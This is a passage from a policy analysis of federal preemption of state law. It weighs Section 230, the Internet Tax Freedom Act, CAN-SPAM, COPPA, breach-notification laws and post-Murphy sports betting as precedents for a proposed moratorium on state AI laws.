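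Some of those changes go beyond what a court might have ordered. In 2023 the same judge ruled, in related injury lawsuits, that Section 230 blocked claims over the failure to limit session length by default or to block use during school hours. The states negotiated similar limits, but the settlement binds only Meta and leaves the scope of Section 230 unresolved. Meta and Snap also settled the next Los Angeles case before a jury could hear it.

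Defenders of Section 230 think the Ninth Circuit has damaged it. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services cannot pay for long lawsuits, even ones they would eventually win, and will remove lawful speech to avoid them. This concern is serious because Meta can afford to wait for an appeal after trial, while a volunteer-run forum may have to settle or close. However, trial judges can still dismiss weak cases early, so the added cost falls mostly on services whose first request for dismissal fails.

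### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in December 2025 that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. A marked-up text from Senator Warner's office takes a narrower approach. It would keep the statute but add language to the list of laws that Section 230 does not limit.

Repeal would return the question of a safety standard to state courts and legislatures. They might impose a duty of care, or they might treat a service like a bookshop and require it to act only after a warning.

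Other bills would impose federal duties directly. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but the Senate had a competing measure. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the chambers disagreed over whether social media companies should owe young users a "duty of care". Congress had left that kind of duty out of Section 230 thirty years earlier. After the House vote, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own covering addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

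### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The Internet Tax Freedom Act was much narrower. For three years from October 1998, it barred new state and local taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a monthly subscription. It also barred taxes that treated online commerce worse than other commerce, and multiple taxes on the same online sale. States that already taxed internet access could continue. Ordinary sales taxes on goods bought online remained legal, although a Supreme Court precedent made them hard to collect from sellers in other states until 2018.

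The act did include a small safety condition. An internet provider got the tax protection only if it offered new customers software to screen out material harmful to minors.

Congress presented the three-year moratorium as time for study and created a commission to recommend a permanent policy. The commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations. Congress extended the moratorium anyway in 2001, 2004 and 2007, twice after letting it lapse. It passed shorter extensions from 2014 and made the ban permanent in February 2016. The states that had kept their old taxes had to stop collecting them in mid-2020.

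Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws like this example because Congress acted early and overrode the states, and the industry thrived. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025) lists the act among laws that "brought greater uniformity and certainty to markets". Thierer, who works at the free-market R Street Institute, argues that Congress let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s and should do the same for AI.

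Alvarez, writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, replies that the act covered one well-defined activity, taxation, and had an expiry date. The AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have reached state laws on employment, health care, housing and elections. Its definitions could have covered almost any computational tool.

Alvarez is right about the scope, but a more basic difference is that a tax on internet access only raises revenue, so barring it leaves no danger unregulated, while barring a state law that requires safety tests might. The expiry date is less reassuring than Alvarez suggests, because Congress kept renewing a three-year pause on these taxes until it became permanent. A moratorium on AI laws could also become permanent, though if it left visible harms unaddressed, it would probably meet more opposition than a tax cut for internet users.

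### Did light rules build the American internet industry?

Thierer argues that the United States leads almost every part of digital commerce because Congress kept both states and federal agencies from regulating it heavily. In his view, fifty state computer bureaus, or a single powerful one in California, would have prevented much of the industry's growth.

The mechanism is plausible for Section 230. A site with millions of posts a day cannot check each one for libel, and a new company may not survive a single large lawsuit. Doctorow (2026) adds in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* that small, well-managed communities are especially vulnerable to legal threats, so losing Section 230 would entrench the largest platforms.

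The evidence that Section 230 caused American leadership is weaker. Thierer's testimony supports that claim mainly by citing his earlier work. A post on Techdirt's *intermediary liability* page quotes *The Economist* blaming European regulation for the continent's dependence on American technology, but the quoted passage is about decades of regulation across the whole economy and doesn't specifically address liability for users' posts. The United States also had more venture capital, leading research universities and a huge market with one main language.

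Better evidence would come from changes in liability that affected some companies and not others. In 2011, the economist Josh Lerner studied one such change, a ruling that reduced copyright risk for remote video recording. He found that venture investment in American cloud computing then rose relative to Europe by at least several hundred million dollars. A technology trade group supported the study, and it concerned copyright, but it suggests that liability rules affect investment. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of Section 230 as cleanly, partly because it applied to the whole country at once.

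The effect of the tax moratorium is easier to test because some states kept their taxes on internet access. Bruce, Deskins and Fox compared states in 2004 and found no evidence that the taxes reduced internet use. This weakens the claim that the act caused much of the internet's growth.

Testing the claim that Section 230 delayed protections also requires a comparison. Section 230 blocked particular claims and laws in Zeran and Backpage, but those cases do not show that the laws would have reduced harm. The Meta settlement may provide a better test if it takes effect, because researchers could compare the sleep, time online and mental health of teenagers who use Meta's apps with those of teenagers who use rival apps without the settlement's limits. If the limits help, that would suggest earlier design duties could have helped too, at least for social media in its current form.

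Both claims could be true, because Congress had more than two options. YouTube had to remove infringing videos on request and spent years in court with copyright owners, yet it grew into one of the world's largest sites. Its history suggests that Congress could have required platforms to act on warnings about other serious harms without preventing the industry from growing, though false complaints would probably have led platforms to remove some lawful speech too.

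## Spam and children's data: one federal rule in place of state rules

Unlike Section 230, the federal statutes on spam and children's data put binding duties on companies. The CAN-SPAM Act (2003) displaced most state spam laws, including a much stricter one in California. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA, 1998) overrode only state laws "inconsistent" with it. Congress never passed a general law on data breach notification, so that field gives some idea of what states do when Congress does not act.

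### California's spam law and the federal one

When Congress took up spam in 2003, unsolicited advertising made up over half of all email, up from about 7% in 2001, according to the findings in the U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2011). *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford, 2005) counted 36 states that already had spam laws. Thirty-two banned some kind of false information, 22 required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, and 21 required senders to offer a way to opt out. Only California and Delaware required the recipient's consent first.

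California's consent rule was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *E-mail Advertisers* (2005), nobody could send an unsolicited advertisement from California, or to a California address, unless the recipient had agreed to it or already had dealings with the advertiser. The law also covered companies whose products the messages promoted, which are easier to trace than spammers because they have to collect money. "If they have to use Visa or MasterCard, we can get the money," the bill's sponsor, State Senator Kevin Murray, said in a CBS News report.

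President George W. Bush signed the federal act on December 16, 2003, and it took effect on the same day as California's law. Its preemption clause overrides state laws written specifically for commercial email, except for the parts that prohibit falsity or deception, so California's consent rule never operated.

| | California's law | CAN-SPAM Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First unsolicited advertisement | Illegal | Legal if it is honest, identifies itself as an advertisement, and gives a postal address and a way to opt out |
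| After the recipient opts out | Applies only to existing customers, since others must opt in | Sender must stop within 10 business days |
| Lawsuits by recipients | Yes, for $1,000 a message, up to $1 million per incident | No |
| Other lawsuits | State attorney general, email providers | Federal agencies, state officials, internet providers |

Suppose a mattress shop buys a list of 10,000 Californians' email addresses and writes to them all. Under the state law, it would have faced up to $1 million in damages, or $100,000 if it had taken careful steps to prevent violations. The mailing is legal under the federal act, and the shop only has to stop emailing people who object.

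Congress had a good argument for a single rule. An email address does not reveal where its owner lives, so even a law-abiding business could not easily tell which state's law applied. But a national rule requiring consent would have solved that problem just as well, and Congress had already banned most unsolicited advertising by fax in 1991. It chose an opt-out rule for email because it didn't regard all spam as bad. Ford quotes a Senate committee that cited marketers' figures showing 37% of surveyed consumers had bought something after receiving an unsolicited email.

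*Congressional Cure-All for Consumers' Clogged Inboxes*, a law firm's note on FindLaw, attributed the act's strong industry support to preemption and called California's law "alarmingly broad". As with Vermont's food labels, a strict state law seems to have helped produce a milder federal one. The federal law also covered people in the 14 states that had no spam law, and it left no regulatory gap.

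### What the states kept

The exception for falsity and deception preserved much of state law. Ford argued that it also let states choose how to enforce the surviving laws, including through lawsuits by recipients, which the federal act doesn't authorize. States also kept their general laws on trespass, contracts, fraud and computer crime.

Courts have since disagreed about how serious a falsehood must be. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Virginia held that CAN-SPAM preempted an Oklahoma law as applied to minor inaccuracies in an email, because Congress had meant to save only laws against something closer to fraud. In *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court read the state's ban on misleading subject lines to cover false claims that a sale was about to end. Washington's law lets recipients sue, so retailers whose advertising misleads still face different rules in different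 states.

### Did the act reduce spam?

The FTC thought the act was working. Its *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (December 2005) counted more than 50 cases against spammers in two years. Staff had also tested 100 leading online retailers. All of them offered a way to opt out, and 89% honored the requests.

However, retailers sent only a small part of all spam, and most other senders ignored the law. MX Logic, a company that sold spam filters, found that at most 7% of spam complied in the act's first year and less than 1% in 2006, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*. *CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) reports that Grimes checked about 1,100 messages six months after the act took effect and found 14.3% compliant, then found 5.7% compliant in a second sample at two years. The two sets of figures differ, perhaps because the checkers applied different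 tests, but both show low and falling compliance.

The evidence on spam volume is harder to interpret. AOL said its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003, but the amount that reaches an inbox depends on both how much spammers send and how much filters block. In 2005 FTC staff posted addresses online and found that one email provider's filter blocked 86% of the resulting spam and another's blocked 95%. A user who switched from the first to the second would see almost two-thirds less spam even if spammers sent the same amount. Providers were also making it harder to send spam from hijacked home computers, which by various estimates sent between 48% and 75% of all spam.

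To measure the law's effect separately, a researcher needs to count spam before filters remove it. Kigerl did roughly this with 2.07 million messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to bait addresses, which existed only to attract spam. Kigerl counted the messages by month and tested whether the trend shifted in January 2004. A program also searched each message for signs of compliance, such as the word "unsubscribe" or a postal address.

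Kigerl found no statistically significant change in the volume of spam, its use of opt-out notices or postal addresses, or the share that appeared to come from the United States. Accurate subject lines became less common, but that decline had begun around 2002, and the program's accuracy ratings often differed from a human checker's.

The failure to detect an effect on spam volume is weak evidence that the law had none. The estimate was a drop of about 12%, but its standard error was so large that the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of about two-thirds. The test would also have missed a gradual effect. Spam kept growing despite the law, and Microsoft put it at 97% of all email in 2009. The inbox improvements that the FTC reported probably came mostly from filters, and the FTC suggested that technology might be the most useful tool against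 spammers who ignored the law.

A later study, Kigerl's *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (2015), found signs that enforcement reduced spam. It compared 5.5 million messages received between 1998 and 2013 with monthly news reports of prosecutions. Less spam followed months with more ongoing trials and convictions, and there was less spam when spammers spent more total days in detention. Fines had no visible effect, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. These are correlations over time, and other events, such as police shutting down a network of hijacked computers, could have produced some of them.

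California's law would probably not have done much better against fraudsters abroad, who were already breaking weaker laws. Its advantage was that it would have let millions of recipients sue the businesses that paid for spam. Kigerl recommended a similar approach in 2015, with a consent rule and lawsuits by consumers. After Canada's consent rule took effect in July 2014, the security company Cloudmark reported a 37% fall in spam sent from Canada. That is encouraging, although the figure comes from one vendor and covers a short period.

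Preemption ended the chance to run the same experiment in California and left only federal bodies able to tighten the consent rule, which they have not done. Congress had asked the FTC to study a national "do not email" list, but in 2004 the agency advised against creating one, partly because spammers might use it to find working addresses (Congressional Research Service's *Spam*). The FTC reviewed its spam rule again in 2019 and left it unchanged. This case fits well with Buzbee's worry about ceilings, that nobody else can revise a rule once the federal government has settled on it.

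### Children's data

Under COPPA, a website or app aimed at children under 13 must tell parents what data it collects and get their "verifiable" consent before collecting a child's personal details. General-audience sites must do the same when they actually know that a user is under 13. Congress told the FTC to write the detailed rule, which took effect in April 2000, 18 months after the act became law. States had few such laws for the act to displace, so few children lost protection in the meantime.

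The rule's obvious weakness was that children could lie about their age. In a 2011 survey of American parents by boyd, Hargittai, Schultz and Palfrey, 55% of those with a 12-year-old said the child was on Facebook, which barred anyone under 13. Many of these parents had helped the child join. COPPA changed what companies asked users but did less to stop them from collecting children's data.

Only the FTC, some other federal agencies and state attorneys general can sue under COPPA. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and New York (FTC (2023)). Children in several states then brought a class action. They alleged that Google had tracked them on YouTube without their parents' consent and that toy and cartoon companies had lured them to channels where it tracked them. Because COPPA gave them no right to sue, they relied on state laws against invasion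 of privacy and unfair business practices.

Google argued that COPPA preempted the state-law claims against it. The act bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same conduct under the act, and Google read "treatment" to include who could enforce the act. A trial judge agreed and dismissed the case.

In *Jones v. Google, LLC* (2023), the Ninth Circuit reversed the lower court, holding that a state law is inconsistent if it contradicts the federal rule or obstructs its purpose. A state law that imposes the same requirements does neither, even if it adds a new penalty. The court also reasoned that a ban on inconsistent state laws implies that consistent ones survive, and that it would make little sense to keep those laws while abolishing every state remedy for breaking them.

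The judges had asked the FTC for its opinion, and the agency agreed with them. It said Google's reading would have the "extreme effect" of giving companies immunity from many traditional state claims. Google sought a rehearing and warned of a conflict with a Third Circuit decision, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman, but no Ninth Circuit judge asked for a vote on the request. In August 2025 Google agreed to pay $30 million to settle the case.

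CAN-SPAM preempts state laws that regulate commercial email unless they target deception, even if they are consistent with the federal rule. COPPA preempts only inconsistent state laws, so injured children could use state law to enforce the federal standard. But *Jones* concerned state claims that matched COPPA, so it doesn't settle whether a state could demand much more than COPPA does for children under 13.

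### How quickly the rules changed

The FTC has updated its children's privacy rule twice, first after 13 years and then after another 12. The first update, in 2013, extended the parental consent requirement to "persistent identifiers", such as the numerical addresses that let advertisers follow a device across websites. The second came almost six years after the FTC began its review in July 2019.

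| Rule | Adopted | In force | Ages covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC update: tracking identifiers, photos, location | 2012 | 2013 | Under 13 |
| California: right to delete one's own posts | 2013 | 2015 | Under 18 |
| California: consent before a company sells data | 2018 | 2020 | Under 16 |
| California: design code for services that children use | 2022 | Blocked by a judge before its 2024 start date | Under 18 |
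| New York: limits on collecting and using data | 2024 | 2025 | Under 18 |
| FTC update: separate consent for sharing data with outside companies, limits on keeping it | 2025 | 2025, with most compliance due by April 2026 | Under 13 |

California alone passed three laws between the two federal updates. The states were also quicker to protect teenagers. The FTC could not extend COPPA to them because Congress had set the age limit in the statute. In 2014 the FTC told an appeals court that COPPA left states free to protect teenagers.

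The states acted faster, but they did not always produce a working rule. A federal judge blocked California's design code on free speech grounds rather than preemption. The FTC's updates were slow but applied to the whole country. The states and the federal government ended up covering different ages and practices, which was possible only because Congress had written a narrow preemption clause.

### Data breach notification

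In July 2003 California became the first state to require companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data, such as a Social Security number or a bank account number with its password. The law attracted national attention in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. After officials in other states asked about their own residents, the company notified about 110,000 more people.

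Other states then copied the idea. Forty-five had breach notification laws by the end of 2009, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in March 2018. Congress set rules for particular industries, including health care, but never a general standard that displaced the state laws. The whole country got this legal right 15 years after Californians had it in 2003. CAN-SPAM covered every state in one day, so the delay is a real drawback of waiting for the states, even if large companies often notified customers everywhere.

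Because states adopted data breach disclosure laws gradually, researchers could measure their effect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes over the same period in states that had not. This controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Kigerl could not make such a comparison for spam because the federal act reached every state at once.

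The study estimated that state breach-notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Customers who receive a warning can freeze their credit, and companies may guard data better to avoid sending one. The effect is modest, and an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The study also relied on FTC complaints, which miss many thefts, but if the warnings made victims more likely to report a theft, the true reduction would be larger than the estimate. This is better evidence of a benefit than any available for CAN-SPAM.

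### The cost of fifty laws

State breach notification laws differ in what data they cover, how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone, and whether it must also inform the attorney general. Some set a deadline of 30, 45 or 60 days, while many require only that the company avoid unreasonable delay. Trade groups for retailers, banks and technology companies have told Congress for years that a company dealing with a breach should not have to spend its first days comparing state laws.

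There is no good estimate of what these differences cost. In a 2018 survey for IBM, the Ponemon Institute put the average cost of notification at $740,000 per breach for American companies. This was the highest of any country in the survey, but less than a tenth of the average total cost of a breach. It also includes work that a single federal law would still require, such as finding the victims and writing to them. A better-known figure, $1 trillion over ten years, comes from a 2022 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, but it covers hypothetical broad privacy laws in all fifty states, not breach notification.

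Companies can limit the burden by following the strictest deadline and the broadest definition everywhere, as carmakers did with California's emission standards. This works less well for the contents of the letters and the reports to officials, which vary by state. The extra cost is probably real but small compared with the cost of the breach, at least for large companies. A small firm with customers in many states may find the legal work harder to afford.

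Industry came closest to a single standard in 2015, when a House committee approved a bill that would have preempted state breach-notification laws. The bill would have required notice only if a breach created a reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm, a narrower rule than several states had. Forty-seven attorneys general urged Congress not to preempt state law, and the bill never became law. The state laws stayed in force throughout, and states kept revising them. In 2014, California extended its law to stolen usernames and passwords, and in 2026 it added a 30-day deadline for notifying residents.

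## Sports betting: a federal ban on state legalization

The federal laws on spam and children's data limited how strictly states could regulate companies. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA, 1992) did nearly the opposite by stopping most states from legalizing sports betting. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2018, and the Court's reasoning affects whether Congress can impose a moratorium on state laws. The years since also provide good evidence of what happens when states open a market with no minimum federal standards.

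### Three federal statutes

The Wire Act (1961) makes it a crime for anyone in the betting business to send bets across state lines by wire. It also bans sending messages that entitle someone to payment and information that helps people place bets. The words "on any sporting event or contest" appear only once, after the ban on sending information, so it is unclear whether they limit the other bans too.

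For decades the Justice Department read the Wire Act as covering more than sports betting. It told Nevada's gambling regulator in 2002 that federal law prohibited online casinos, and between 2005 and 2011 it won at least 17 convictions over non-sports betting. In 2011 its Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, decided that the whole act covered only sports, which let states sell lottery tickets online. The office reversed itself in *Reconsidering Whether the Wire Act Applies to Non-Sports Gambling* (2018), reasoning that a phrase like the act's "on any sporting event or contest" normally modifies only the item next to it. New Hampshire's lottery sued, and a federal appeals court restored the sports-only reading, according to Justia's *New Hampshire Lottery Commission v. Rosen* (2021). WLF Legal Pulse (2021) reported that the department then gave up its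 2018 position.

Sports betting across state lines was illegal under all of these readings. The department had asked Congress in 1998 and 2000 to clarify the act, but Congress did not change the wording, so the legality of other online gambling depended on how officials and judges read one phrase.

PASPA made it unlawful for a state to "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize by law" betting on sports. It exempted Nevada, Delaware, Montana and Oregon, which already allowed some form of it. According to SCOTUSblog, New Jersey had a year to set up betting in its casinos but did not act in time. PASPA carried no criminal penalties, but it let the attorney general, and sports leagues whose games were involved, ask a court to stop violations.

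The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (2006) barred gambling businesses from knowingly accepting card payments or transfers for illegal online bets, and it led to rules requiring banks and payment companies to try to block those payments. It relied on other laws to define which bets were illegal. In *California v. Iipay Nation of Santa Ysabel* (2018), the Ninth Circuit said the act did not create "any additional substantive prohibitions". The act also exempted lawful bets that began and ended in one state. White & Case's *First Circuit Rejects DOJ's Expansive View of Wire Act* traces the 2011 opinion to the tension between that exemption and the Wire Act.

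### Betting without a regulator

None of the three statutes set a minimum age for bettors, limited advertising or required bookmakers to pay winners. The Congressional Research Service's *Sports Gambling in School* explains that most federal gambling laws exist to reinforce state ones, and PASPA likewise relied on state bans to protect the public. In 2010, a bettor in Ohio whose offshore site refused to pay out had no American regulator to complain to.

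Many people bet on sports despite the ban. In 1999, the National Gambling Impact Study Commission, a federal body, reported that Bloomberg News had counted about 800 gambling-related websites by December 1998, 60 of them with real-time betting. The commission also estimated that Americans bet between $80 billion and $380 billion a year illegally on sports, against about $2.8 billion legally in Nevada. *Legalizing Sports Betting in the United States* (Minton, 2018) used these figures to argue that PASPA had failed. The range is so wide that the estimate is little more than a guess, but illegal operators clearly had most of the market.

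Measured the same way as the other cases, PASPA left a regulatory gap of almost 26 years. However, the state laws that remained were bans, which are stricter than any licensing rule. The bans protected people who would have bet only if betting were legal and easy, but did little for those who used offshore sites.

### Why the Supreme Court struck PASPA down

New Jersey legalized sports betting in 2012, and the courts blocked the law. In 2014 the state repealed part of its own ban instead, allowing betting at most casinos and racetracks but keeping the ban for people under 21 and for bets on New Jersey's college teams. The sports leagues sued again, arguing that a selective repeal still "authorized" betting, and won in the lower courts.

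In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey, with seven justices agreeing on the central point. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) sets out the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and giving orders to state legislatures is not one of them. The Court had used this anti-commandeering rule in 1992 against a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste or take ownership of it. In 1997 it used the rule against a law that made state officers check the backgrounds of handgun buyers.
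2. An order not to pass a law is still an order. The leagues said the two were different, and the Court called the distinction "empty".
3. PASPA gave such an order. A state authorizes betting whenever it repeals part of a ban, so PASPA forced legislatures to keep bans they wanted to drop.
4. The Supremacy Clause only tells courts which law wins in a conflict. The federal law must rest on one of Congress's listed powers, and it must regulate private actors, either by restricting them or by giving them rights.
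5. PASPA's ban on authorization did neither, so it was not a valid preemption provision.

PASPA also barred private people from running a betting business under state law. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* notes that this clause would have qualified as preemption because it regulated private conduct. The Court struck it down too, because a majority thought Congress would not have wanted it to stand alone. Congress could therefore have banned sports betting directly in 1992 and still could.

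### Why *Murphy* is a limited obstacle to a moratorium

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is also phrased as an order that states "may not enact or enforce" certain laws, so the leagues could reasonably ask why it was valid if PASPA was not. The Court answered that a law's substance matters, not its phrasing. The airline act gave carriers "a federal right to engage in certain conduct", subject only to federal limits, while PASPA gave no one any rights.

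Four hypothetical statutes show how this distinction works.

| What Congress enacts | Effect on a betting company | Valid under *Murphy*? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No company may take sports bets | Federal law forbids its business | Yes |
| No state may legalize sports betting | State law forbids its business, and the state cannot change that | No |
| No state may restrict sports betting | It can take bets free of state limits | Probably |
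| No company may take sports bets, except in states that meet federal standards | It can operate wherever the state qualifies | Probably |

Under *Murphy*, Congress cannot make states keep a restriction, but it can probably still override one itself. That fits poorly with the view that the case was a general victory for the states.

Lawyers disagree about whether Congress can preempt state law by granting a right alone. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Court as requiring a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved, which a moratorium with no federal rule would lack. Hung thinks the AI moratorium the Senate rejected strained constitutional limits because it would have blocked state laws even where they did not conflict with federal law.

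Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, argues that such a moratorium would be bad policy but constitutional. The Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal rules were too limited. Riggs also gives the example of a valid law that sets federal drug-labeling requirements and overrides state ones. If Congress repealed only the federal requirements, the part overriding state rules would not become an order to the states. Courts already strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted, and Riggs thinks Congress must be able to block such laws by statute.

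If a moratorium blocks only new laws, it is also hard to identify a federal right that people in different states share. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then blocks new state AI laws, and Montana passes the same ban a month later. Students in Montana may use AI for essays while those in California may not. Riggs answers that both groups have a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law, in this case one passed after a certain date. The House's 2025 text avoided the problem because it barred states from enforcing any AI law, old or new.

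Riggs has the better argument on the whole, mainly because the Court described the airline act in terms of rights. But the airline act left some federal constraints in place, and the Court has not ruled on a statute that removes state rules from an industry and leaves no federal ones. Drafters could reduce the risk by writing the moratorium as an immunity for companies, as Riggs suggests. Companies could probably enforce it themselves, since courts have read wording like the airline act's as letting private parties sue to block state laws, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

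### What states did with their new freedom

Six states legalized sports betting within a year, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. By July 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia had done so, and most allowed it online. The Congressional Research Service's *Sports Betting and Consumer Finance* (2026) reports that legal bets grew from $4.9 billion in 2017 to $166.9 billion in 2025.

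Sports betting rules vary by state. Most states set the minimum age at 21, though some allow younger bettors. Exchanges such as Kalshi, which offer sports contracts under federal rather than state rules, generally admit customers at 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026). Some states ban bets on local college teams or on individual players. Ohio forbids betting advertisements on college campuses, and Massachusetts forbids betting with credit cards.

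Many states require betting companies to let customers cap their own deposits, but rarely require the companies to impose a cap. A voluntary cap mostly helps people who already know they have a problem. States also keep self-exclusion lists of people who have asked to be barred from betting. Someone on New Jersey's list can drive to Pennsylvania and bet there, unless the company applies the exclusion in both states.

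### Effects on household finances

States legalized at different times, so researchers can compare them, as economists did with data breach laws. In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio used credit reports for about 7 million people to compare states that had legalized betting with states that had not. They also estimated the added effect of online betting in states that already had betting in person. Legal betting of any kind lowered average credit scores by 0.7 points, and adding online betting lowered them by about 12. Bankruptcies and overdue debts also rose. According to Front Office Sports, a 2024 draft estimated that the likelihood of bankruptcy rose by as much as 25–30% four years after online legalization.

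Goss and Mangrum, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a smaller effect. They compared two groups, counties in legal states and counties within 15 miles of a legal state, with counties at least 60 miles away. *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that legalization raised spending at online sportsbooks about tenfold and that about 3% of people took up betting. The share of people with a seriously overdue debt rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. If new bettors accounted for the whole increase, their rate of seriously overdue debt roughly doubled. The abstract of the full study, *Sports Betting Across Borders* (2026), reports that the median credit score fell by about one point.

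The 12-point estimate is probably too high. If 3% of people take up betting and nobody else's score changes, the bettors' scores would have to fall by about 400 points each to lower the average by 12, on a scale from 300 to 850. The New York Fed's figures are easier to believe, although a median can miss large losses among a few people. Even so, debt problems became more common after legalization in both studies.

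*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) used household spending records to compare households in states that allowed online betting, before and after the change, with households elsewhere. Betting reduced saving rather than replacing other gambling or spending, and among financially constrained households it increased credit card debt and overdrafts. An early version of the paper found that each dollar bet reduced net investment by roughly $2, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Sports betting is soaking financially constrained households*. In slides from January 2025, which drew on 230,000 households, Baker and colleagues estimated the reduction at about $1. The lower figure is more plausible, since losing a dollar on a bet cannot by itself take two dollars out of savings.

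Evidence on addiction is less direct. In a 2025 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, Yeola and colleagues found that internet searches for help with gambling addiction between the *Murphy* ruling and June 2024 were 23% higher than expected from earlier trends. Some of that increase could come from people who saw a helpline mentioned in a betting advertisement, so it does not show that addiction rose by 23%.

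These results are also evidence against the old claim that PASPA merely drove betting underground. If legal sportsbooks had only taken customers from offshore sites, their opening should not have increased debt problems. Spending data can miss cash bets with a local bookmaker, so some betting may well have moved from illegal to legal companies. But much of it seems to be new, which means the state bans had been preventing some harm.

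### A proposed federal minimum

The SAFE Bet Act would create the first federal standards for the betting industry's treatment of its customers. Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko introduced it in September 2024 and again in March 2025. It would ban sports betting nationwide except in states whose programs the Justice Department approves, according to an outline from Tonko's office. The Congressional Research Service had suggested this structure right after *Murphy*, because the ban would apply to private companies and states could choose not to take part.

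To qualify, a state would have to meet federal standards on advertising, affordability and the use of AI. PolicyRisk's *SAFE Bet Act of 2025* lists several of the proposed rules:

- Customers could make no more than five deposits in 24 hours, and none by credit card.
- Companies would have to check that a customer could afford to bet more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in 30 days.
- A national self-exclusion list would cover every state.

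These rules would be a floor. The American Gaming Association, which represents the industry, called the bill a "slap in the face" to state legislatures and regulators, Gaming Intelligence reported. Carmakers and food companies, by contrast, asked Congress to override the states. Betting companies do face extra costs from differing state rules. Loyola University Chicago's *Sports Gambling in the Post-Murphy Landscape* describes how they must adapt their customer checks to each state. But the bill would not remove any state's rules, so the industry's opposition fits the earlier bargaining example.

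The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee. Its sponsors renewed their push in 2026, but Tribal Gaming's *What the SAFE Bet Act would mean for tribal sports betting* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass soon.

### Did the freeze leave states unprepared?

PASPA probably kept states from gaining useful experience as betting moved from casino counters in 1992 to phones by 2018. If a few states had legalized it during that time, others could have seen the effects before deciding, as they did with data breach laws over 15 years. Instead, many states wrote their rules within a few years of each other. The first studies of household finances appeared in 2024, when 38 states had already legalized betting.

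But many states had already regulated casinos for decades, and New Jersey had licensed online casino games since 2013. Nevada also offered a model, since it has long required customers to open betting accounts in person. Iowa and Illinois at first had similar requirements, partly to help local casinos, but dropped them by 2022. Inexperience does not explain well why they gave up a rule that would have slowed the growth of online betting.

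Tax revenue better explains why states have legalized sports betting. States collected nearly $3 billion from it in 2024. A state that keeps its ban still bears the harm from gambling when residents bet across the border, but it collects none of the tax. In a policy simulation, Goss and Mangrum found that this gives states with cities near a legal neighbor a stronger reason to legalize. A state with strict limits may similarly lose bettors to a neighbor with loose ones, and federal minimum standards would reduce that spillover.

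Massachusetts, which opened its market in 2023, adopted tighter rules than many earlier states, so some states may have learned from others. The freeze may therefore partly explain why the first laws were weak. It is a poorer explanation for rules that have stayed weak more than eight years after *Murphy*, because states have been free to change them the whole time.

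## Autonomous vehicles: states kept off vehicle design while federal rules lagged

Since 1966 the federal government has regulated how American vehicles perform, while states license drivers and write traffic law. An autonomous vehicle (AV) blurs that division because its software does the driving. Congress has considered bills since 2017 that would put AVs mainly under federal authority, but none has become law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, still has no standard for how an AV must drive. States decide which companies may use their roads, but they have mostly not regulated vehicle design.

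### The 1966 vehicle safety act

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum performance standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet every applicable standard and don't need government approval before selling them. NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle violates a standard or has a dangerous defect.

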